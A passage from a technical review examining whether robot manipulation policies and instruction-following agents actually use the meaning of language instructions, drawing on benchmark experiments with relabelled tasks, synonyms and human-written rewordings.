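Liu and colleagues relabelled LIBERO's tasks this way, replacing the instructions with labels such as "Task 5". They used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks, most of which involve two steps, and the policy learned them one after another. The policy, ResNet-T, encodes each image with a convolutional network and passes the results to a transformer, together with the encoded label.

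The researchers trained the policy on each task for 50 passes through its 50 demonstrations. To limit forgetting, they mixed in stored demonstrations from earlier tasks, a method called experience replay. They tested the policy in 20 attempts after every five passes, and changed only the label between conditions.

They measured performance in three ways:

- Forward transfer is the average success rate on a new task over eleven tests, from before training on it to the end. It rewards learning quickly as well as learning well.
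- Negative backward transfer is the average drop in success on a task after the policy has gone on to later ones. Lower is better.
- Area under the curve combines the two, by averaging success on a task during its own training and after each later task.

| Label | Forward transfer | Negative backward transfer | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, BERT | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
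| Instruction, CLIP | 0.52 ± 0.00 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.01 |
| Instruction, GPT-2 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Task number, BERT | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.01 |

The values are means over three training runs, with standard errors. The policy forgot slightly more with task numbers, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

The relabelling argument predicts only that the lowest possible loss is the same. Forward transfer also depends on how fast the policy learns, and in this experiment real sentences didn't measurably speed up learning. One might have expected them to, because two of the tasks are "put both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket" and "put both the alphabet soup and the cream cheese box in the basket", and a policy that connected the shared words could have reused part of what it had learned.

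The data don't establish Liu and colleagues' explanation that the encodings worked as bags of words. A bag of words ignores word order but still records which objects the sentence mentions. Under the relabelling argument, we would expect similar scores whatever the encodings contained, so the scores can't show what the policy took from them. Shuffling or rewording the instructions would have been a better test.

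The result is also weaker than it looks because it comes from LIBERO-Long. Chen and colleagues' policy lost little performance there when it had no instructions, so it could identify most of the tasks from the images. Changing the label can't make much difference to a policy that barely needs one. LIBERO-Goal would have been a harder test because the policy needs a label there.

Liu and colleagues also ran this comparison with only one network and one learning method. Even when the network trained on all ten tasks at once, it reached only 0.48 on the last measure. Many of its failures were probably failures of movement, which could hide a modest benefit from language. The language encoders were frozen, whereas most VLAs train their language part. The comparison also had the network learn tasks in sequence, whereas VLAs usually train on all the tasks together.

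### A policy with no language at all

More recent evidence comes from *MINERVA* (Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa, 2026), which trains a policy without a language encoder. The policy has a table with 40 rows, one for each task in LIBERO's four standard sets, and learns the numbers in each row during training. The image encoder is also trained from scratch, so the policy has no pretraining on either words or objects. The researchers then shrank the policy until it stopped working.

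| Policy | Parameters | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA-0.5M | 0.54 million | 94.4% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 89.8% | 95.05% |
| MINERVA-1M | 0.99 million | 97.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 92.8% | 96.75% |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | 97.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The comparison with π0.5 is approximate because π0.5 was scored on 10 attempts per task and MINERVA on 50. The 96.75% for MINERVA-1M is also the best of three training runs, the worst of which reached 94.6%. Still, a policy with no access to language came within a few points of a VLA thousands of times its size, so standard LIBERO can't require a policy to interpret instructions. Relabelling shows that a policy could in principle succeed without interpreting them, and MINERVA shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy.

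Sendai and colleagues then changed the table in the finished MINERVA-1M without changing any other weights. When they gave each task the row of another task in its set, average success fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. When they gave every task the row of the first task in its set, success was 10.0% on Spatial, 10.0% on Goal and 8.8% on Long, about what we would expect if only the first task still succeeded. On Object, 22–36% of attempts still succeeded, presumably because the scene partly revealed the task.

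Sendai and colleagues conclude that following instructions on standard LIBERO is mostly a matter of selecting a memorised task. This is clearly right for MINERVA, which uses its label only to select a task. The experiment also shows that a high LIBERO score isn't evidence of more than selection, but it doesn't show how π0.5 or any other VLA uses a sentence. Nor does it compare a label with a sentence inside the same network, so we can't tell from it whether language would have helped MINERVA.

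Chen and colleagues' policy did fairly well on Long without any label, whereas MINERVA failed on Long when its label was wrong. These results are compatible because a policy can come to depend on a label it could have done without, if the label is easier to learn from.

A policy can identify its task by combining a label with the image. LIBERO-90, a larger set of 90 short tasks, has only 74 distinct instructions. Sendai and colleagues numbered the instructions instead of the tasks, so tasks with the same instruction shared a number. The policy succeeded in 93.6% of attempts at tasks with a shared number, against 95.1% for the others. The image evidently supplied most of the information missing from the number. This was a single training run with 10 attempts per task, so the 1.5-point gap may be noise.

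### Comparisons in which the label mattered

In other experiments, agents given sentences have done much better or much worse than agents given arbitrary labels. *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated table with five coloured balls. In each of 80 tasks, the agent had to push one ball to a given side of another. Each task had nine wordings for training and nine others for testing. Some agents received the sentence as encoded by BERT. Another received a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the sentence.

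The agent with one-hot codes succeeded in 86.5% of attempts on the training wordings, while the two agents with BERT succeeded in 60.7% and 64.0%. Language made the task harder to learn, although the best achievable performance should have been the same. Pang and colleagues attribute the gap to BERT's encodings. When they plotted the encodings of 90 sentences in two dimensions, the nine wordings of a task were scattered across the plot, so the agent may have treated them as separate tasks. This suggests that a pretrained encoder does not necessarily put rewordings close together, though two-dimensional plots can distort distances.

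On the new wordings, the success rate of the agent with one-hot codes fell to 47.6%, while the agents with BERT reached 54.0% and 64.2%. The one-hot agent's rate is still surprisingly high, since a code that never occurred in training should not identify any task. Pang and colleagues describe the codes as positions in a three-dimensional array. If the wordings of one task shared a coordinate, the code would partly reveal the task, which would also help explain the high score in training. This is a guess, but the possibility makes the 47.6% hard to interpret.

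Real sentences can also be poor labels because a network can easily confuse two sentences whose embeddings are nearly the same. The relabelling argument doesn't account for this, since it assumes that any two distinct labels are equally good. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) describes a policy that often completed the wrong LIBERO-Goal task when its language encoder was frozen. Fine-tuning a CLIP encoder worked much better.

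The strongest result in favour of language on trained tasks comes from Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*. They trained a policy on 18 tasks in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. The dataset has one instruction per task, so they generated 50 paraphrases of each for training and another 10 for testing. They then swapped the language encoder and kept the rest of the policy the same:

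| What the policy received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.3% |
| One-hot code | 37.4% |
| Instruction, T5-base | 44.5% |
| Instruction, BERT-base | 47.8% |
| Instruction, mmBERT-base | 50.6% |
| Instruction, Qwen3-VL language model | 54.3% |
| Instruction, Gemma 2 | 55.0% |
| Instruction, NeoBERT | 55.6% |

The one-hot code scored 18 points below the best encoder. If the code stood for the task, it should have worked at least as well as a sentence the policy had never seen, because it identified the task unambiguously and the policy had trained on all 18 tasks. The limited number of attempts adds an uncertainty of only about 1.2 points to each average. Each version was trained only once, but chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

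One possible reason is that related tasks share words, so practice with one door helps with another. The relabelling argument doesn't exclude this benefit of language, because it concerns what a policy could achieve, not how fast it learns. Another possibility is that the one-hot code was a weaker signal than the sentence. An instruction arrives as up to 32 separate lists of numbers, and the action part of the network can draw on each of them. The label may work so well in MINERVA because it also adjusts the image encoder.

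Researchers could separate these explanations with a control that gives each task another task's paraphrases throughout training and testing. The policy would then receive equally rich labels with the wrong meaning. If success stayed near 55%, the format of the sentences would explain the gap, but if it fell towards 37%, their meaning would explain it.

The differences between encoders are easier to explain, because every test sentence was a new wording and the policy depended on the encoder to place it near the training paraphrases. Frozen NeoBERT scored 8 points higher than BERT, and fine-tuning it gave no improvement. Sun and colleagues did not test new tasks or objects.

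### Language on new tasks

Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, say that one-hot codes are sufficient for a set of training tasks but do very poorly on new ones. They measured the difference on new tasks in an experiment where a simulated arm had to put one of three objects into one of two containers. Each of the 300 tasks had a one-sentence instruction that followed the template "put [object] in [container]" and could identify the object by name, colour or shape.

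In the harder version, the policy trained on 198 tasks and was tested on the other 102, which involved new objects and new words for colours and shapes. The success rate was 4.9% with one-hot codes and 17.1% with sentences encoded by MiniLM, a small pretrained language model. In the easier version, only the words for colours and shapes were new, and the success rate was 8.4% with one-hot codes and 25.4% with sentences.

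Those scores are low, and a policy could reach some of them by luck. With three objects and two containers, a random choice is right one time in six, or 17% of the time, but the arm often failed to carry out the task. A policy trained directly on the test tasks succeeded in 69.3% of attempts in the harder version and 61.7% in the easier one. If those figures roughly measure how reliably the arm carries out a task, random choice would succeed about 12% and 10% of the time. Policies given sentences did slightly better than that in the harder version and clearly better in the easier one. Policies given one-hot codes did worse than random choice in both, probably because an untrained code disrupts the policy's movements.

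The language in this experiment was as templated as LIBERO's, with one fixed sentence per task. It still helped on new tasks, because the 198 training tasks had overlapping words and the encoder already had some knowledge of the new words. Templates alone therefore don't prevent a policy from using meaning. LIBERO also has few tasks and tests policies on the same sentences they were trained on, so a policy gains nothing from interpreting them.

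### Turning the sentence into a task label on purpose

If the set of possible tasks is fixed, interpreting an instruction means identifying the requested task, whatever the wording. Some systems do this as a separate step, which suits ALFRED because it has seven task types. FILM, a modular system for ALFRED, uses fine-tuned BERT models to predict the task type and the objects and places involved. A fixed template for that type then turns the prediction into a list of subtasks, such as finding a potato and heating it. The parts that move the agent work from this list and don't need the original sentence.

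Such a system uses task identifiers by design. It can still handle varied language if its classifier can, and ALFRED's human-written goals give the classifier varied examples to learn from. A task identifier is therefore a problem only when the system can't find the right one for a new sentence. Sendai and colleagues similarly propose that a separate planner choose MINERVA's skills by number. When they tested MINERVA on reworded instructions, they gave it the original task's number, so its success rate of about 97% is not evidence that it can handle different wording.

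Pang and colleagues built a system of this kind for their table of coloured balls. It first learns a code for describing changes on the table from 100,000 recorded movements, each with a description. A translator then learns to turn sentences into this code, and the agent receives only the code. The agent succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on the training wordings, far more than the agents that received BERT's encodings directly. On new wordings it succeeded in 78.3%. The agent and the tasks were the same in both tests, so the loss of 21.6 points very probably came from the translator.

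## What happened when agents trained on templates were given human wording?

In 2020, three research groups trained agents on sentences generated by a program and then tested them on sentences written by people. Where the researchers measured performance on both, most of the agents did much worse on the human sentences. It is harder to tell how much of the drop was due to wording, because people who write their own instructions also change the content, and only one group tested changes in wording alone.

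### Human instructions in BabyAI

Marzoev and colleagues wanted to train agents on cheap synthetic sentences and still have them follow natural ones. They trained their agent on a million demonstrations of a BabyAI level that has about 40,000 possible sentences. They then showed Mechanical Turk workers videos of completed tasks and asked for instructions that would make a robot do the same, and the workers wrote about 5,000.

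The workers never saw the original commands, so they described each task in their own words. For "put a yellow box next to a gray door", one worker wrote "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door". "Block" and "beside" only change the wording, but the worker also left out the door's colour and added its position on the screen. BabyAI's grammar can't express "top door", because its location phrases, such as "on your left", are relative to the agent. The agent also sees only the part of the grid in front of it, so it may be unable to identify the top door even if it can interpret every word.

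To handle such sentences, Marzoev and colleagues replaced each one with the nearest sentence in the synthetic language. Their example is "I want the dark blue crate adjacent to the opening":

1. A program picks out the noun phrases, here "the dark blue crate" and "the opening".
2. It lists the patterns with which the grammar can start, such as "put the ... next to ...", leaving gaps for the parts it hasn't chosen yet.
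3. BERT turns the human sentence and each pattern into vectors, by averaging its vectors for the individual words. BERT learned to fill gaps in text during pretraining, so it can process an unfinished sentence.
4. The program calculates the cosine distance between the human sentence and each pattern, 1 − u·v/(|u||v|), where u and v are their vectors. It keeps the closest patterns and discards any with the wrong number of noun phrases.
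5. It fills each gap with the phrase from the grammar that is closest to the corresponding human phrase. "The dark blue crate" should become "the blue box", and "the opening" should become "the door".
6. It chooses the finished sentence with the smallest total distance and gives it to the agent in place of the human one.

The total distance in the last step is the distance between the whole sentences plus 0.1 times the distances between matching noun phrases. The noun-phrase distances are included because sentence vectors don't reliably record which colour belongs to which object. Without them, the program may confuse "the yellow door" and "the red ball" with a red door and a yellow ball. If they count for too much, the program picks a sentence with the right objects but the wrong action.

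| Method | Human examples in training | Success on human instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | none | 56% |
| Agent with BERT word features | none | 54% |
| Nearest sentence, by whole-sentence distance | none | 59% |
| Nearest sentence, with noun phrases | none | 63% |
| Agent alone, fine-tuned | 2,048 | 59% |
| Agent with BERT word features, fine-tuned | 2,048 | 53% |

These results don't show how much success the agent lost when given human wording, because Marzoev and colleagues give no success rate for the synthetic sentences, only that good performance on them took a million demonstrations. They also didn't test the agent without an instruction, so some of the 56% may come from tasks it could complete by luck or by inferring the task from the scene.

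The nearest-sentence method gives a rough lower limit on the effect of wording. It uses the same agent and changes only the sentence, so the 7 points it gained must come from tasks that the agent could perform but did not recognise from the human description. The true effect could be much larger, because the method helps only if the synthetic language has a sentence with the same meaning and the program finds it. There is no such sentence for "the top door". The results also lack margins of error, so the differences of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

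BERT's word features didn't help, which is surprising because the nearest-sentence method relies on the same model. Marzoev and colleagues think the agent overfitted to the few word vectors it saw in training. In their other experiment, which translated questions into database queries, BERT features raised average accuracy on human questions from 19% to 35%, close to the nearest-sentence method's 37%. The results may differ because a million demonstrations with the same few dozen words give a network far more opportunity to specialise than a few hundred synthetic questions do.

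### Human goals in ALFWorld

BUTLER, the agent in ALFWorld, learned household tasks in a text game by imitating a rule-based expert. Shridhar and colleagues then tested it in ALFRED's simulated 3D rooms. An object detector turned each camera image into a sentence for the agent to read, and a separate controller turned the agent's text commands into movements. With templated goals, the agent succeeded in 19% of tasks in rooms it had trained in and 10% in new rooms. With goals that crowd workers had written for ALFRED, those figures fell to 8% and 3%.

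The agent therefore lost well over half of its successes, but the counts are small. There were 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones, and successes in the new rooms fell from about 13 to 4, averaged over three runs. Counting partial success makes the loss look a little smaller. The share of goal conditions the agent met, such as heating the right object, fell from 31% to 17% in familiar rooms and from 20% to 12% in new ones.

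Much of the agent's difficulty had nothing to do with language. In the text game, it succeeded in 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in new ones. In the 3D rooms, it lost many of these successes to missed objects, collisions and objects that didn't fit where they were supposed to go. Shridhar and colleagues tested human goals only in the 3D rooms. Testing them in the text game would have better separated the effect of the goals from these other problems.

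They also trained a separate agent for each type of task:

| Training tasks | Familiar rooms, templated goals | Familiar rooms, human goals | New rooms, templated goals | New rooms, human goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 30% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Examine in light | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean and place | 32% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Heat and place | 17% | 8% | 16% | 5% |
| Cool and place | 5% | 7% | 19% | 17% |
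| Pick two and place | 15% | 6% | 8% | 0% |
| All six types | 19% | 8% | 10% | 3% |

An agent trained only on cleaning tasks can ignore whether the goal says "clean", "wash" or "rinse" and use only the names of the object and the destination. This might explain why human wording didn't reduce success at cleaning in new rooms, and reduced it little or not at all for cooling. But the heating agent could ignore its verb too, and its successes fell by at least half. Each cell of the table covers only 13 to 35 tasks, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

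The nouns may have been a bigger problem. BUTLER's network compares every word of the goal with every word of the room description, so with a templated goal it can match identical object names. If a person writes "couch" and the description lists a "sofa", the agent has to have learned that the two words mean the same thing.

Shridhar and colleagues called the results encouraging, which is fair if one expected the agent to fail completely. They were surprised that it completed a non-trivial share of the tasks despite all the new verbs and nouns, particularly in pick and place, and they suggested adding methods like the one from Marzoev and colleagues. But the loss is probably larger than different wording alone would cause, since no rewording method can restore a destination that a worker left out.

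### Replacing one noun at a time

Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) ran the best-controlled of the early experiments, reported in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. Their agent moved around a simulated 3D room containing a bed, a tray and three movable objects, such as a mug, a train and a robot. Its instructions were templated, such as "Put a mug on the tray". The attempt ended in failure if the agent put the wrong object on the bed or tray, or the right object in the wrong place, so an agent that chose the object and the location at random would succeed one time in six, or 17%.

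After 30 million attempts of reinforcement learning, the agents succeeded on 97–99% of the training instructions. Hill and colleagues then replaced the object noun, the destination noun or both with synonyms that native English speakers had suggested, such as "cup" for "mug" and "box" for "tray". The task and the rest of the sentence stayed the same, so the test isolates the effect of wording, which the BabyAI and ALFWorld tests could not do. A perfect score wasn't realistic because some of the synonyms were loose. "Keyboard" became "piano", and "helicopter" became "airplane" even though a plane was also among the objects.

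A further test used instructions that crowd workers wrote in their own words. Each worker saw a room with one red object and a white bed or tray and, without mentioning the colours, wrote an instruction to put the red object on the white one. These instructions contain 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates. They include misspellings ("Keep the cup in atub") and misidentified objects, such as "tractor" for the train.

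Hill and colleagues compared several instruction encoders. Some learned a vector for each word from scratch. Others split words into pieces, as BERT does, so that a misspelt word can share pieces with the correct one. Three used BERT in full, with its weights frozen. The simplest of these averaged BERT's output, and the other two passed it through an attention layer trained with the agent. In one of those two, the attention layer also received image features. Another encoder used only BERT's input vectors, so a word had the same vector in every sentence. In some versions, the researchers added typos during training by giving each character a 1% chance of being replaced by a neighbouring one on the keyboard.

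| Encoder | Training wording | New object noun | New destination noun | Both nouns new | Human instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fixed vectors, averaged | 99% | 59% | 22% | 15% | 39% |
| Words from scratch | 99% | 48% | 9% | 3% | 36% |
| Word pieces from scratch | 98% | 30% | 24% | 10% | 42% |
| Words from scratch, typo noise | 97% | 61% | 27% | 17% | 45% |
| Word pieces from scratch, typo noise | 97% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
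| BERT's input vectors | 99% | 57% | 47% | 36% | 55% |
| BERT, averaged | 99% | 94% | 74% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT, attention layer | 99% | 96% | 69% | 56% | 54% |
| BERT, attention with image | 99% | 93% | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT, attention with image, typo noise | 98% | 88% | 79% | 70% | 70% |

### Why an agent can do worse than chance

The encoder that learned words from scratch fell from 99% to 3% success when both nouns were new, although random placing would have succeeded 17% of the time. When only the destination noun was new, the agent still had the familiar word for the object and only had to choose between the bed and the tray. Guessing should have succeeded about 50% of the time, but the agent succeeded in 9% of attempts, so the unfamiliar word evidently made it perform worse than if it had guessed.

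All five encoders without pretraining scored between 9% and 36% on this test, which is probably too consistent to be explained by agents mixing up the two new destination words by chance. An agent that took "box" to mean the bed and "mattress" to mean the tray would select the wrong behaviour and fail every time. This could happen by chance because the vector for an unseen word is arbitrary, but then some of the five encoders should have scored above 50%.

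More likely, the unfamiliar word disrupted the agent's behaviour, so that it often placed nothing. The 17% for random placing applies only if the agent always puts some object on the bed or the tray. During training, the agents also practised two other tasks, lifting a named object and putting one on the floor near the tray, and an agent that fell back on either would score zero.

The effect of typo noise supports this explanation. An encoder that handles whole words treats a misspelling as an unknown word, so typo noise gives the agent practice at acting when a word is unknown, but no information about synonyms. Typo noise raised success with two new nouns from 3% to 17%, the same rate as random placing, and success with a new destination from 9% to 27%.

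In a simpler task, where the agent only had to find and lift one of two objects, the same encoder, without typo noise, scored 58% on synonyms. Guessing would score 50%, and no encoder fell more than 2 points below that. Hill and colleagues don't explain the below-chance scores or report what the agents did in failed attempts, so the disruption explanation remains an inference.

The agents' scores fit a slot-wise key, in which each noun controls its own part of the task, better than a whole-sentence key. With a whole-sentence key, changing one noun would make the instruction unrecognisable, so changing the other should do little further damage. Instead, the losses multiply. Agents with words learned from scratch scored 48% with a new object and 9% with a new destination. The product is 4%, and they scored 3% with both. For all five encoders without pretraining, this calculation comes within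 3 points of the measured score.

### Synonyms and free instructions need different repairs

BERT removed most of the drop in success caused by synonyms. The version that averaged BERT's output succeeded 94% of the time with one new object noun and 57% with two. The version that used only BERT's input vectors succeeded 57% and 36% of the time. Both the input vectors and the output contain information about which words are similar, but the full model also adjusts each word's vector to the sentence around it.

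The encoders rank differently on free human instructions. Averaged BERT scored 49%, below the 56% of an encoder that had no pretraining but split words into pieces and was trained with typo noise. Many of the human instructions keep a noun from the template, as in "place mug in the basket", so they require less knowledge of synonyms than the test with two new nouns. But they also contain spelling mistakes, which that test does not. Only the encoder that combined BERT with typo noise did well on both sets of instructions, scoring 70% on each.

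Hill and colleagues compared this 70% with the 69% success rate of people who controlled the agent themselves and followed the same kind of instructions. People failed because instructions were ambiguous ("Put a toy on the bed" when any of the objects could be a toy), because objects such as the car and the bus looked alike, and occasionally because they fumbled the controls. Hill and colleagues conclude that their best agents must be close to perfect when an instruction gives them a reasonable chance of success.

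This conclusion is too strong. The human figure comes from five testers and, it seems, 20 attempts each, so its margin of error is about 9 points either way. More importantly, the agent and the people may have failed on different instructions even though their averages were equal. The agent failed in 21% of attempts when only the destination noun changed and the sentences had no spelling mistakes. Some of its failures on human instructions were probably of the same kind, while some of the people's failures came from problems with the controls or the picture.

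### Renamed objects and actions in BabyAI-Text

By 2023, language models were good enough to serve as the whole agent. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) turned BabyAI into a text game called BabyAI-Text. The agent is a 780-million-parameter version of the language model Flan-T5. It reads its goal, a list of possible actions and a description such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". At each step, it calculates the probability of each action's name as a continuation of the text and picks an action according to these probabilities. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the whole model.

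After training the agent, Carta and colleagues tested it with changed vocabulary. New object nouns, such as "tree", did not reduce its success, and invented names such as "faze dax" reduced it by only 13%. But when they renamed the actions, for example from "go forward" to "move ahead", success fell by 87%, to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.01 on the same test, so training had carried over slightly to the new names. Carta and colleagues assume that the agent had overfitted to the vocabulary of the actions.

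The test with new nouns is less demanding than it seems, because the new noun appears in both the goal and the description of the room. If the goal is "go to the faze dax" and the description mentions a faze dax two steps ahead, the agent only has to match the words. Matching is almost the only way an agent could handle an invented name. Carta and colleagues did not test goals that paraphrase the description, such as "go to the sphere" in a room whose description mentions a ball. In Hill and colleagues' room, by contrast, the agent had to connect the new noun to an object in an image.

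Renaming the actions changes the phrases the agent chooses between, so it isn't a rewording of the instruction either. It still shows how closely fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to particular words, even in a model trained on many examples of both "go forward" and "move ahead".

In another experiment, Carta and colleagues swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right" throughout training. The model started worse than usual, because it first had to unlearn what the words meant, but then converged about as fast as with the normal meanings. Pretraining makes a model initially favour the real meanings of words, but further training can replace them.

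Carta and colleagues also tested a true paraphrase from BabyAI's grammar, "do A, then B" and "do B after A". Both forms occurred in training. The researchers gave the agent two prompts that differed only in this wording and tracked which action it preferred during training. It soon learned to choose the correct action with "then". It ended up favouring the wrong direction with "after", which puts the second task first in the sentence. This is a single pair of prompts, though Carta and colleagues report that success rates were consistent with this result.

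When the researchers translated the entire game into French, the trained agent's success on the simplest task fell to 0.02. An agent acting at random would have scored 0.30, so, as in the experiment by Hill and colleagues, a trained agent given unfamiliar input did worse than one that had learned nothing. Flan-T5 can translate simple French sentences, so it had some knowledge of the words.

In *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024), Szot, Mazoure and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, on 5,000 BabyAI demonstrations. The resulting agent succeeded in 40% of attempts on instructions reworded with synonyms. Szot and colleagues compare this with 55% for the agent from Carta and colleagues, which read a description of the room instead of looking at a picture.

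Neither figure measures how much the synonyms lowered performance. Szot and colleagues give no score for the original wording, and it isn't clear that the two agents took the same test. The comparison refers to the part of the earlier paper about new object nouns, and 55% is far from the 0.12 for renamed actions. The newer agent's results also ranged from 90% for going to an object to 8% for putting one object next to another, so many of its failures were probably due to the difficulty of the task.

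### What pretrained encoders did and did not repair

BERT helped a lot in the 3D room, but it did nothing for the BabyAI agent and left ALFWorld's agent, BUTLER, with less than half of its successes. Part of the reason is how each agent used BERT. BUTLER had only BERT's vectors for individual words, and a network trained on templated goals combined them. The closest equivalent in the experiment by Hill and colleagues is the encoder with BERT's input vectors, which also lost much of its success when the nouns changed.

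The amount of newly trained network between BERT and the actions may also matter. Hill and colleagues froze BERT's weights because they expected fine-tuning to cause substantial overfitting to the templates. Even with BERT frozen, adding a trainable attention layer slightly reduced success with two new nouns, and adding one that also received the image reduced it by 10 points. Adding typo noise more than reversed that loss. The nearest-sentence method avoids the problem because the agent only receives sentences of the kind it trained on.

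Larger language models can do much better on simple rewordings. Szot and colleagues also trained LLaVA on Language Rearrangement, a set of household tasks with instructions such as "store all the fruit in the fridge". The agent chooses from 70 ready-made skills with names such as "pick apple". It succeeded on 94% of the training instructions and 92% of rephrased ones, a difference well within the variation between its two training runs.

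The agent's ability to handle rephrased instructions did not depend on matching their words to meaningful skill names. When the researchers replaced the names with strings of digits, the agent became worse at the tasks overall, but its success rate was 72% on training instructions and 74% on rephrased ones.

The same agent, with the skill names restored, did much worse when the instruction was changed in other ways. Success was 31% when the instruction described an object instead of naming it, and 0% when it identified things by their spatial relations. These instructions may also be harder to carry out, because the agent has to work out from the image which object they mean. Adding irrelevant text doesn't create that difficulty, since the task and the original words stay the same, but success was still 66%.

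## Do policies trained on CALVIN follow instructions in other words?

CALVIN's training data contain about eleven wordings of each task, and recent policies score almost perfectly on the standard test. But when researchers replaced the test sentences with rewordings written by a language model, most of the policies they tried completed about half as many tasks.

### The standard test

The standard test consists of chains of five tasks. In one chain, the robot has to open the drawer, push a block into it, take a block out, stack two blocks and close the drawer. Mees and colleagues built 1,000 different chains from CALVIN's 34 tasks. They left out impossible chains, such as those where the robot would have to put a block into a drawer it has just closed, and repetitive ones, such as those where it would move the sliding door left, right and left again.

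Each chain runs as follows:

1. The robot arm starts in a neutral position, so that its pose gives no hint about the first task.
2. The policy receives the first instruction and has 360 steps to complete the task, which is 12 seconds at CALVIN's 30 actions per second.
3. A program checks the state of the simulator. If the task is complete, the policy receives the next instruction and continues from wherever the arm and the objects now are.
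4. The chain ends at the first failure, or after the fifth success.

The main score is the average number of tasks completed per chain, from 0 to 5, which I'll call chain length.

 It equals the share of chains with at least one success, plus the share with at least two, and so on up to five.

Chain length exaggerates a policy's failures because a chain ends at the first one. If every task succeeds independently with the same probability p, the expected chain length is p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵. This is 4.30 when p = 95% and 1.94 when p = 70%, so losing about a quarter of successes on single tasks cuts the expected chain length by more than half. The success rate on the first instruction is a better measure of how much rewording hurts performance, because no earlier task can affect that result.

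### A new room with familiar language

CALVIN has four versions of its desk, A, B, C and D, which differ in their textures and in the positions of the drawer, sliding door, light button and switch. In the two most common settings, policies are tested in D. The easier setting, ABCD→D, uses all four versions for training. The harder one, ABC→D, uses only A, B and C, so the training data does not include the test environment.

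Scores have risen a great deal in both settings. The best policy that Mees and colleagues tried in 2022 completed all five tasks in 0.08% of chains, even though it was trained and tested in the same environment. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports a chain length of 4.80 on ABCD→D, with all five tasks completed in 91.8% of chains. On ABC→D, *VLA-Adapter* (2025) reports 4.50 for a policy with half a billion parameters.

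ABC→D, which researchers often describe as a test of generalisation, does test it for vision, but the language changes much less. The tasks are the same 34 as in training. Mees and colleagues state that the test sentences are new, but these seem close to the training sentences. In *DISCO*, Hao, Kelvin and colleagues (2024) single out the instructions for pushing blocks as absent from the training data, which would be odd if all the test sentences were absent.

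The standard test does not require sentences. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives some of its policies a graph of a logical formula for each task instead of an instruction, and scores them on the same 1,000 chains. The paper describes CALVIN as measuring sustained execution from the states that earlier tasks leave behind. A good chain length shows that a policy can tell the tasks apart and carry them out in sequence, but it is little evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar wording.

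### Fifty rewordings per task

Two papers from ByteDance directly measured the effect of new wording. *Vision-Language Foundation Models as Effective Robot Imitators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboFlamingo, a policy built on a vision-language model with three billion parameters. During the test, instructions were drawn at random from 50 synonymous ones that GPT-4 wrote for each task, a setting the paper called "enriched". *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-Training for Visual Robot Manipulation* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2023) did the same for GR-1, a much smaller policy that first learned to predict the next frames of first-person videos, and called the setting "unseen language".

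Every policy in the table was trained in all four environments. HULC and RT-1 are older policies, and MT-R3M is a comparison policy that Wu and colleagues built around a pretrained image encoder.

| Policy | First instruction, standard | First instruction, reworded | Chain length, standard | Chain length, reworded | Chain length lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULC | 88.9% | 71.5% | 3.06 | 1.82 | 41% |
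| GR-1 | 94.9% | 76.4% | 4.21 | 2.17 | 48% |
| RoboFlamingo | 96.4% | 72.0% | 4.09 | 1.85 | 55% |
| MT-R3M | 75.2% | 51.2% | 2.08 | 0.92 | 56% |
| RT-1 | 84.4% | 49.4% | 2.45 | 0.86 | 65% |

The two papers are not independent evidence. They share several authors, and their figures for HULC and RT-1 are identical, so both papers probably report the same test runs for those two policies.

On the first instruction, the policies lost between 17 and 35 points. This is a substantial loss for tasks they could usually perform, but most of the policies still performed the right task after most rewordings. Luck can explain little of this, because many tasks are possible from the neutral starting position. These policies are therefore poorly described as using the whole sentence as a key, since such a policy would fail on any unfamiliar sentence. They may have learned what the training wordings have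 in common, or relied on familiar words such as "red" and "drawer" that many of the rewordings keep.

Some of the rewordings also change the task. Li, Liu and colleagues print 15 examples and say that they keep the original meaning, but at least three do not. "Change the position of the red block to the right" is meant to tell the robot to rotate the block, and two instructions for lifting a block out of the sliding cabinet call the cabinet a "mobile drawer" and a "rolling drawer". CALVIN's desk also has a drawer, so a policy that understood those two instructions would look in the wrong place. Other examples are correct but unnatural, such as "Hide the item gripped in sliding stash" from GR-1's test. There are too few examples to estimate how much of the loss comes from bad rewordings, but the share is unlikely to be negligible.

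### Searching for instructions that fail

Random rewordings show how a policy does on average. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, instead searched for instructions that a policy should be able to follow but can't. Red teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail. Their method works in a loop:

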